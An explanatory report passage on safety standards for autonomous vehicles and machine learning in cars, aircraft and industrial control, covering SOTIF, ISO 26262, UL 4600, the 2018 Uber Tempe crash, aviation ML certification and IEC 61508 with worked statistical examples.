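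Only the objectives in the 2019 document are binding. Developers choose their own methods and argue that they have met the objectives, which is closer to what Holloway wanted for aircraft software than to the graded lists of techniques in ISO 26262. This approach makes the document vague, and SemiWiki reports that Shuler found SOTIF too philosophical for engineers to use in design and testing. Yoshida quotes Shuler's overall verdict that SOTIF was useful and necessary but not sufficient.

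### 275 million miles without a death

The hardest objective to meet is showing that few dangerous scenarios remain. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to show that autonomous cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As with software tests under IEC 61508, 95 per cent confidence takes a failure-free run about three times as long as the average interval between failures. The exact multiple is −ln(0.05), which leaves a fleet with exactly the human death rate only a 5 per cent chance of completing the run:

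−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years, and the makers could not change the software during that time.

Even then, a good system could easily fail the test. By design, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a death. Cars twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance.

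The 2019 document contains the same formula. ISO acknowledges that the distances can be impractically long and suggests several ways to shorten them. The most important is to test one function against an event much more common than a death.

For the emergency brake, developers start with the rate of rear-end collisions that the public already tolerates. Suppose a country has 30 million cars, each travelling 15,000 km a year, and 100,000 rear-end collisions a year. That is one collision for every 4.5 million km of driving. The developers then simulate how following drivers would react to a false alarm, using data on reaction times and the gaps between cars. If one false alarm in ten leads to a collision, a false alarm every 450,000 km would cause collisions at the existing rate:

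4,500,000 × 0.1 = 450,000 km

The developers therefore need to drive about 280,000 miles (450,000 km), roughly a thousandth of Kalra and Paddock's figure. A brake that only just met this target could add as many collisions as already occur, so ISO includes a safety factor that lengthens the distance. Driving 450,000 km without a false alarm would give only 63 per cent confidence that the brake meets the target. Reaching 95 per cent would take three times the distance, though ISO allows developers to skip the extra driving if the rest of their model is cautious enough.

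This makes testing practical, but it shows only that one function is unlikely to cause many collisions of one type. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a car that does all the driving is as safe as a person, and that question can't be divided up as simply.

Developers can also count simulated driving and experience with earlier models. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* assessed a draft of ISO 21448 and found no details on how to combine simulation with testing on tracks and real roads. Developers most need help finding hazards they haven't anticipated, but simulation is weakest there because a simulated road contains only the objects that somebody put in it.

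### Can anyone show that the unknown is small?

Developers are supposed to argue that area 3 is small, but they cannot count scenarios they have not thought of. Finding and fixing many of them does not prove that few are left.

Two hypothetical emergency brakes each give a false alarm every 100,000 km on average. The first has 10 triggering conditions, and the car meets each about once in a million km. The second has 1,000, and the car meets each about once in 100 million km. If engineers drive each car for a million km and fix every trigger they meet, they will find about six of the first brake's 10 triggers, which cuts its false alarms to about one every 270,000 km. They will find only about 10 of the second brake's 1,000, so it will still give a false alarm about every 101,000 km. If the engineers keep meeting triggers they have never seen before, that is a sign that they have the second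 kind of brake, but they still won't know what the remaining triggers are.

The best reply is that safety depends on how often cars meet dangerous scenarios, not on how many exist. If a finished system drives 3 million km without a false alarm, in conditions that match its customers' driving, its makers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it gives fewer than one per million km. This holds however many triggers remain, and nobody has to identify them in advance. ISO similarly describes the aim for area 3 as a sufficiently low probability of encountering its scenarios.

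As with any such test, the result no longer applies if the system or its surroundings change. The test also doesn't provide a way to fix a system that fails. The second brake would fail, and its engineers would have no quick way to improve it.

The 2022 edition therefore added a clause on monitoring cars after sale, so that makers can learn from scenarios their tests missed. This is sensible, but customers and other road users will meet some of those scenarios first. Regulators have not settled how much of this risk is acceptable. When ISO presented the provisional document to a United Nations working party on automated vehicles in early 2019, members discussed what the minimum level of safety should be, according to ISO's *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019). In September 2025 a delegate from Tsinghua University told the same working party that unknown scenarios persist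 even after extensive testing. The delegate proposed an index of how completely a maker has covered the known dangers and how credibly it has tested for unknown ones, according to UNECE's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025). The required level would rise in steps, as vehicle emission limits have.

### Machine learning and the software rules

SOTIF dealt with what ISO 26262 left out. Machine learning also caused trouble for what it included, because its software rules assumed that people write programs from a specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, carried out a gap analysis at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They went through the standard's ten parts looking for places where a trained model would need different treatment from an ordinary program, and found five problem areas:

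- Drivers may become complacent about a capable system, which creates a hazard without a malfunction.
- Training can introduce new kinds of fault, for example through a poor set of examples.
- A set of training examples replaces the complete specification that the standard expects.
- A single model may do the whole job, leaving no separate components to check.
- Many of the required software techniques apply only to written code.

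The third problem is the most fundamental. Under ISO 26262, developers trace each piece of software back to a requirement and from there to a hazard. But nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, so engineers train the software on examples instead. Salay and colleagues proposed partial rules where possible, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, and backups, such as training two recognisers on different data so that a disagreement would reveal a possible mistake.

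For the last problem, the researchers assessed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. They sorted the 34 that apply to individual software units by whether they work unchanged for a neural network, need adapting or don't apply. Testing boundary values works unchanged because it doesn't depend on what is inside the unit. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, needs adapting because people can't read a neural network in the same way. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes doesn't apply because a trained model has no equivalent. About 40 per cent of the unit techniques don't apply.

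The techniques are not equally valuable and classifying them depends on judgment, so the figure doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the protection disappears. It may also understate the problem, because the researchers assumed that ordinary code would still connect the units. They advised against letting one model do everything from camera image to steering command. They also recommended that ISO define techniques by their purpose, such as making software easier to understand, so that developers could meet the same purpose in other ways. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and proposed adaptations and additions.

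ISO again responded with a separate document. ISO (2021) presented the project to the UN working party that September, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, reached the publication stage in October 2024, seven years after the Waterloo analysis. It describes a framework that covers safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for a safety argument. The document addresses both poor performance, which falls under ISO 21448, and malfunctions, which fall under ISO 26262. The two are hard to separate in a trained model, since a gap in the training data could count as a development fault or as a limit on performance.

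### The revisions under way

Both older standards are now under revision. Preparation for a third edition of ISO 26262 began in autumn 2023, according to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). UL Solutions did not expect publication before 2027. It expected the new edition to keep the existing requirements, make Part 6 more suitable for machine learning, add guidance on training data and align with ISO/PAS 8800. If this is right, the software rules themselves will change about ten years after Salay and colleagues recommended the changes.

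DIN's *Road vehicles* dates the project's formal start to October 2024. Comments on a second working draft closed on 3 March 2026, and several stages remain before publication. The draft scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, so the committee has so far kept the division of labour it chose for SOTIF.

The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. DIN lists its start date as 14 October 2025, and ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's published scope still matches the 2022 edition's and excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

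## Vehicles without a driver and UL 4600

The integrity levels in ISO 26262 depend partly on how easily the driver could keep control. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure can't apply directly to level 4 and 5 vehicles. The paper proposes adding a measure of how reliably the car can switch to a backup system that brings it to a safe stop.

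Drivers also do work that ISO 26262's integrity levels don't capture. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes four such duties. Drivers deal with situations the designers never thought of, and they notice when conditions, such as a sudden downpour, are beyond what the car can handle. They make room for other people to work, such as fire crews. They also obey the law, even where a computer might calculate that rolling through a stop sign is safer.

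Driverless taxis in San Francisco showed how easily a design can leave out these duties. By August 2023 the city's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which the taxis interfered with emergency work. A taxi that stops because it can't handle a situation is unlikely to hit anything, but it may block a fire engine. Nobody proved that any of these incidents injured someone, and a standard that covered only crashes would have missed most of them.

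### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The car first detected the woman from roughly 350 feet away, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet within Uber's own limits on automatic braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that explains why the car didn't stop.

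| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
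| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the system finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and relied on the operator to step in. But the operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

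The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division and no corporate safety plan. The operator was therefore Uber's main protection against almost every weakness in the system.

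### From a talk to a standard

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Wagner, the chief executive of Edge Case Research, were working on this problem before the crash. In 2016 they listed the absence of a driver as one of the main obstacles to testing autonomous vehicles with the usual methods. On 26 April 2018, about five weeks after the death in Tempe, Wagner spoke at a UL event about the state of the technology. Deborah Prince, who managed standards at UL, then began talking to Wagner about writing a standard, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

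Koopman, Wagner and their colleagues argued that a driverless vehicle needed a single safety case covering everything that affects its safety. Existing standards could each support part of that case. Nobody yet knew which designs would work best, so the new standard would specify what the safety case had to address and leave the design to the developer. Both the safety case and the standard would change with experience.

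Edge Case Research worked with UL on the draft, and a panel of 31 people reviewed it. Its members came from companies including Uber, Nissan, Intel and Liberty Mutual Insurance, as well as universities, the US transport department and a consumer group. The panel dealt with hundreds of comments before approving the text, which UL published on 1 April 2020. The revision lag was about four years, counted from the 2016 warning, though work on the standard took less than two.

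The timing suggests that the Tempe crash helped start the project, though the published account does not say so directly. The NTSB's findings probably had little influence on the first edition, because UL had released a draft for review in October 2019, a month before the NTSB adopted its report. UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and the NTSB did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing with an operator on board, as Uber was doing in Tempe.

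### A small safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence may be a test result, a calculation or a service record.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one district at up to 30 mph. Its main claim is that the risk of hitting a pedestrian there is acceptably low, so it must first say what it means by acceptable. At 30 mph a taxi travels 13.4 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is:

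13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20 metres

The company divides its main claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi detects pedestrians at least 30 metres away | 30,000 recorded encounters with no late detection | The recordings include few people in yellow clothing |
| It predicts when they will enter its path | Track tests and simulations, including crossings away from crosswalks | Real pedestrians hesitate and turn back |
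| It can stop within 20 metres | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | The test cars had new tyres |
| It stops operating when conditions make the other claims false | Tests in sudden rain and fog | The taxi may not recognise an unfamiliar condition |

The argument is that a collision can happen only if at least one of these claims fails. A reviewer should check the evidence for each claim and then look for anything the list leaves out. This list leaves out the possibility that a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. The taxi could detect the child at once, predict the child's path correctly and brake perfectly, and still not stop in time. The company therefore needs another claim, perhaps that the taxi slows to 20 mph beside parked vehicles, because at that speed it can stop within about 10 metres.

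The evidence for detection also needs more work. With no late detections in 30,000 encounters, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of late detections is below 1 in 10,000, if the recordings resemble the streets where the taxis will operate. The company can't tell from the recordings how often the taxi brakes for pedestrians who aren't there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the voting draft of UL 4600 required developers to report the rates of both missed objects and false detections.

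### Assessing the argument

UL 4600 lets developers use any sensors and software they like, but they must explain why the result is safe. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology. The standard has no crash test, and UL (2020) stated in its announcement that the standard does not set pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk.

Most of the first edition's 281 pages list topics for developers to consider, called prompt elements, which range from mandatory to recommended. They include a black strip of tyre tread on fresh black asphalt and lightning striking a moving vehicle. Developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle. The lists are meant to catch omissions like the child behind the van.

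The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's prompt lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Developers are supposed to add hazards that the lists omit, whereas engineers once treated the list of ways a relay could fail as complete.

Someone independent of the development team must also assess the safety case. Koopman and colleagues called for an external assessment when they first proposed the standard, partly for transparency, but the published version lets the assessor be an employee of the same company. A company that meets the standard receives no certificate and need not tell anyone.

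### Finding false assumptions in service

A safety case can be convincing and still rest on a false assumption, as Boeing's case for the 787 battery did. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that should stay within a set limit if a claim in the safety case is true. Some of these measurements are taken while the vehicles are in service.

In the taxi example, the company claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians are detected late. If its fleet encounters a million pedestrians a month, it should record no more than about 100 late detections. A computer can find these by going back through the recordings. Once a pedestrian is close and clearly visible, the computer can work out when the taxi should first have detected that person. If it finds 150 late detections in a month, the claim is false even if the taxis haven't hit anyone, because a true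 average of 100 would almost never produce that many by chance.

The company would notice the problem much more slowly if it tracked only collisions. If one late detection in 1,000 leads to a collision, the fleet will have a collision about every seven months instead of every ten. The company would need about a decade of collision records to have even a fair chance of noticing the difference.

An indicator can also miss things. This count won't include a pedestrian the taxi never detects, so people would have to check a sample of the recordings. At Tempe, a count of how often the system reclassified an object might have exposed the tracking problem before anyone died, but only if Uber had thought to collect it and set a limit.

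### Three editions in three years

| Edition | Published | Main content or changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 April 2020 | General requirements, with prompts written mainly for light road vehicles |
| Second | 15 March 2022 | A stronger role for the assessor; revised requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors, object tracking and getting out of the vehicle safely |
| Third | March 2023 | Driverless trucks, mainly through new examples |

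The change to the assessor's role was probably the most important. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, describes an assessor who mainly checked whether the safety case was complete and traceable. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)*, the assessor must now also examine whether the technical content is acceptable. An assessor doing only the earlier kind of audit could have approved the taxi company's case even though it omitted the parked van, as long as every claim had evidence attached.

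According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, UL had begun a separate standard for trucks, but the panel decided that trucks were too similar to cars to need one. Work on the third edition was due to start in April 2022, and UL published it 11 months later.

UL could move this quickly partly because it uses continuous maintenance. Under UL Standards & Engagement's *ULSE Inc. ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025), anyone can normally propose a change to any part of a standard at any time by submitting new wording and reasons for it. The chair, usually a UL employee without a vote, decides whether the proposal is ready for a ballot, which can be as short as 14 days. A proposal passes if most members return a ballot and two-thirds of the votes are in favour, excluding abstentions and irrelevant objections. Substantive changes made in response to comments go back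 to the committee and the public for at least four more weeks. No interest group may hold more than half of the committee's seats. These rules postdate all three editions of UL 4600, but Koopman was already describing continuous maintenance in 2021.

Voting rules explain only part of why UL 4600 took less time to develop than DO-178C. The DO-178C committee needed near-unanimity among more than 100 regular participants, and it had to protect companies that already relied on the old text. UL's panel was much smaller, started from a draft and had no existing users to protect. It also avoided the most contentious question by not setting an acceptable level of risk.

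The 2025 rules also end formal interpretations. Anyone who finds a requirement unclear must instead propose better wording, which should prevent commentary from building up as it did around DO-178B.

UL has since revised the standard less often. Koopman expected an update every year or two, but in mid-2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed the third edition as the most recent. Continuous maintenance makes it easy to start a revision, but someone still has to propose changes and persuade the panel to accept them. Frequent changes also create work for developers, who may have to revise their safety cases each time, although UL 4600 lets them keep using an older edition during a reasonable transition period.

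### Objections to the safety case

*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) criticises UL 4600 for providing no road-test benchmarks and no criteria for safety or performance. Two companies could both follow the standard yet accept very different risks. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard's definitions let whoever writes a safety case decide what "safe" means.

Koopman replies that the industry has not settled on a technology, so a detailed test could lock in today's designs. A statistical pass mark would also be hard to apply before launch, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggests it might require 275 million miles without a death. These are good reasons not to prescribe sensors or a single road test, but they don't justify letting each company choose its own acceptable level of risk. A regulator could set that level without dictating any design.

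The people who write a safety case also want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson of MIT warned in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Britain had already seen an example in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An independent adviser had also failed to prevent the mistake.

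UL 4600 offers some protection against this. Its prompts cover topics that a developer might prefer to skip, the assessor looks for weak reasoning, and the indicators can contradict the argument after launch. But the Nimrod case shows that an independent reviewer can fail too, and an assessor who works for the developer may find it harder to object. Koopman and Widen also warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to choose the least burdensome reading of definitions. Publishing safety cases would let outsiders look for mistakes, but UL 4600 doesn't require it, partly to protect commercial secrets.

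The alternatives to a safety case also have weaknesses. A company can design its product to pass a fixed test, and the disputes over IEC 61508 and DO-178B showed that following a list of prescribed methods does not ensure a safe result. A safety case at least states its assumptions so that someone can check them, which was hard to do with the 787's certification documents.

### Use by companies and regulators

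Adoption of UL 4600 is voluntary, and companies need not announce that they follow it, so nobody can reliably count its users. Uber was one of the standard's most visible supporters. In July 2019, the year after the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division published its own framework for a safety case and let others use it freely. The division's head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first members of the UL panel.

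Waymo, Google's sister company, was more reserved. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls UL 4600 a "suggested standard" and, in the passage describing it, does not commit to following it. Engineers at the truck developer Torc Robotics, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on ISO 26262, treat UL 4600 as the framework for the overall safety case and use the ISO standards to support parts of that case.

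American regulators have been slow to require anything similar. In 2019 the NTSB urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require safety reports from companies testing automated vehicles, and to evaluate those reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. In December 2020 NHTSA discussed UL 4600 in a request for comments on a possible federal framework, but did not make the standard compulsory. In July 2026 the government was still developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). By then, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities.

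On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audits, and monitor vehicles in service, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems that August. The UN requirements resemble parts of UL 4600, but audits and monitoring are common in other safety rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence that UL 4600 influenced them.

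## Machine learning in aircraft and industrial control

UL 4600 was a new standard, so its panel could write it with machine learning in mind. The committees for aircraft and industrial control already had standards that companies relied on. Like ISO 26262, these were based on the assumption that people write programs from a detailed specification. Engineers who train a neural network, however, specify only the overall task. They collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs match the examples well enough.

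### The Statement of Concerns

SAE International, which publishes standards for aircraft systems, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Americans call it G-34 and Europeans call it WG-114. Its first job was a gap analysis. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) explains that members needed to know how and why the existing standards failed before they could write a new one. The committee's brief allowed six months for the analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the American edition of the same 61-page document, came out on 30 April 2021, at least 16 months after the committee began.

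The committee had no accident to examine. More than three years later, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft still contained no AI components. The committee's members were predicting that their standards would fail, much as HSE had done with microprocessors in 1981.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the main concerns. A trained model's behaviour comes from data, so there are no detailed written requirements to check it against, and nobody can trace a particular weight to the requirement it serves. Tests that cover all the code reveal little about the model. The committee also worried about gaps in the training data, unexpected behaviour, outputs that neither designers nor pilots can explain, and the effect of a model's errors on the conventional systems connected to it.

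### One image and 100 per cent coverage

Suppose a small neural network finds the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. Pilots have other guidance, so the safety engineers assign the software Level C. The program multiplies pixel values by weights, adds the results, replaces any negative total with zero, and repeats this for several layers.

A single image runs every statement and, because some totals will be negative and others positive, tests both outcomes of the only choice in the calculation. The coverage tool therefore reports 100 per cent after one test. An untrained network with random weights couldn't find a runway, but the tool would report the same figure for it.

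A programmer who wants an ordinary program to treat snow-covered runways differently writes a branch, and the coverage tool shows whether any test has reached it. The network has no such branch, and whatever it has learned about snow is spread across thousands of weights that it uses for every image.

Many of DO-178C's other objectives still work.

| Objective for ordinary software | Does it work for the network? | New evidence |
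|---|---|---|
| Set the level from the worst effect of a malfunction | Yes | None |
| Write detailed requirements | Only for the overall task, such as the largest acceptable position error | A description of the operating conditions, and requirements for the data |
| Trace requirements to code | No, because no weight has its own requirement | Records linking the model to its data and training run |
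| Cover the code with tests | No, because one image covers it all | Tests on separate images that represent the operating conditions |
| Test on the aircraft's computer | Yes | Checks that the installed network performs as well as the trained one |
| Show that the program finishes in time | Yes, and easily, because every image needs the same number of calculations | None |

The check on the installed network matters because engineers train the network on powerful computers and may then round its weights to fit a smaller processor, which can change the outputs.

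Most of the new evidence is statistical. As in the driverless taxi example, the engineers need about 30,000 error-free approaches to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000. They can't count each image as a separate test, because consecutive images are nearly identical. At 30 images a second, 30,000 images are less than 17 minutes of video, or perhaps eight approaches.

Even 30,000 real approaches could hide a weakness. If the aircraft uses 50 runways in four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and three surface conditions, there are 3,000 combinations, with only 10 test approaches for each. Suppose that the network passes all 10 at one snowy airport at dusk. The highest error rate there that is consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

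1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 per cent

The engineers will reply, reasonably, that a network that works in snow at 49 airports will probably work in snow at the fiftieth. This is an assumption about generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on inputs unlike those in its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to put a numerical limit on the risk of poor generalisation, and it funded a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to do this.

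Mathematical proof can sometimes replace the statistics. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford analysed experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. They proved, for example, that one network always advised a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They could define "close" and "from the left" exactly because the networks had only a handful of numerical inputs, such as distance. Proof is much less help with the camera, because nobody can define "contains a runway" as a formula about pixels.

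### An approval that avoided the hardest objectives

The American avionics company Collins Aerospace chose an easier first case. Its network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Bad advice would have only minor consequences, so the software is Level D.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the two sides agreed on how this evidence would satisfy existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. One of the three authors, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's account.

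The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing approval process, but it is weak evidence about more critical software. At Level D, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing code back to requirements, so Collins did not have to replace the two objectives that cause the most trouble. Collins could also check its network against the algorithm that the network replaced. The runway network has no such reference, so people have to label its images.

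### The draft standard and its dates

The joint committee is writing a standard for machine learning that SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The standard adds a stage between the standards for whole aircraft systems and DO-178C. Engineers treat one or more models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single unit. They write requirements for the unit, manage its data, then train and check the models. They then implement the unit as ordinary software under DO-178C, which is unchanged. Like DO-178C's supplements, the new standard affects only companies that use the technology it covers.

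According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, the first issue of the standard will apply only to models that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, and only up to Level C. It leaves out security and human factors, and members have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. Stopping at Level C is sensible given the arithmetic above, since even 30,000 perfect approaches fall far short of demonstrating the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures.

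The committee has also kept aviation's habit of not giving software a failure rate. Its presentation describes an installed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But a model that meets its requirements will still make some mistakes, so the engineers who design the rest of the aircraft need to know how often. The committee accepts this in the same presentation, where it equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds.

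SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. An earlier version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a publication target of 31 December 2025, but by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee had planned a companion report of worked examples for the second quarter of 2026, and EUROCAE now expects it by mid-2027. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group, had reported similar concerns in May 2020, so the revision lag already exceeds six years.

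The two main regulators have different complaints about the draft. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support Europe's new rules. The FAA thinks it emphasises the development process too much and the finished model too little, which is close to Fenton and Neil's 1998 criticism of software standards. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties they can measure, such as the model's expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

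The FAA is right that a well-documented process doesn't guarantee a good model. But measurements of the finished model depend on the test data. If engineers collected all the training and test images in summer, the network could score well and still fail in snow. An assessor would discover this from the data collection records, so the process evidence is necessary too.

### European rules and American projects

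EASA is writing general rules first. It classifies AI systems by their relationship to the people who use them. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act in cooperation with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the lettered software levels in DO-178C.

| Date | EASA document | Content | Position in autumn 2026 |
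|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for trained models at Levels 1 and 2 | In use as guidance |
| November 2025 | First rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had still to publish its responses |
| June 2026 | Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
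| Promised for 2026 | Second rule proposal | Applies the general specifications to each area of aviation | Not yet published in September 2026 |

The dates come from two EASA sources (both 2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators and one on the third concept paper. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported the promise of a second proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the position that September. The first proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, so EASA was also meeting a legal obligation.

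The concept papers introduced "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learns from data. The papers are guidance, but EASA can apply them to a particular aircraft through a special condition. EASA said it would at first accept only models that were outside levels A and B and were trained with labelled examples before use. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

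The FAA has started with individual projects. An advisory committee recommended a plan for AI in 2022, and the agency released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). In the roadmap, the agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that do not change in service, because they require only that a system does its job and that its failures are acceptably rare or mild. But it calls the existing guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate" for these models. It therefore proposes to keep the regulations and change the accepted ways of complying with them, beginning with low-risk uses.

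The American approach produced the Collins agreement while Europe was still consulting on general rules. But it risks repeating a problem that arose under DO-178B, when agreements about one aircraft did not bind the regulator on the next. European applicants will eventually know more of the requirements in advance, but EASA is writing its rules with little experience of real products. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the two systems remain separate, companies may have to certify the same model twice.

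### IEC 61508's line about AI

The industrial standard IEC 61508 already mentioned AI in its 2010 edition. In Part 3, which covers software, a table of methods for software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table gives no recommendation for or against this method at SIL 1 and advises against it at SILs 2 to 4.

The entry concerns AI that diagnoses and corrects faults while a system is running. The standard had become ambiguous, because one assessor could read the entry as a warning against any machine learning above SIL 1, while another could decide that it didn't cover a network that recognises people near a machine. Developers who took the more permissive reading still didn't know what evidence to produce, because most of the other tables were designed for handwritten code.

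ISO and the IEC responded with TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), has an annex that assesses how each software method in IEC 61508-3 applies to AI, much as Salay and colleagues had done for cars. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated January.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assure it:

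- Class I technology can meet the existing functional safety standards. An example is a short formula whose few coefficients come from data and agree with known physics.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. A small neural network with a well-defined task might qualify.
- Class III technology can't meet them, and engineers know of no adequate set of additional methods.

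It then sorts uses by how much they could affect safety. The storage tank with the overfill trip can illustrate each one.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within the safety system | Stops the pump when a camera shows the tank is nearly full |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making its decisions | Looks for signs of wear in the float switch |
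| B1 | Makes automatic decisions during development | Writes part of the trip's program |
| B2 | Assists development without making such decisions | Suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Stays outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly | Runs the pump in normal operation |
| D | Stays outside, with enough separation that it can't affect safety | Forecasts next month's deliveries |

The right approach depends on both the class and the use. A Class III model is a poor choice for deciding when to stop the pump (A1), but a company may be able to let it run the pump (C) if there is a conventional trip as a backup. The company then doesn't have to prove much about the model.

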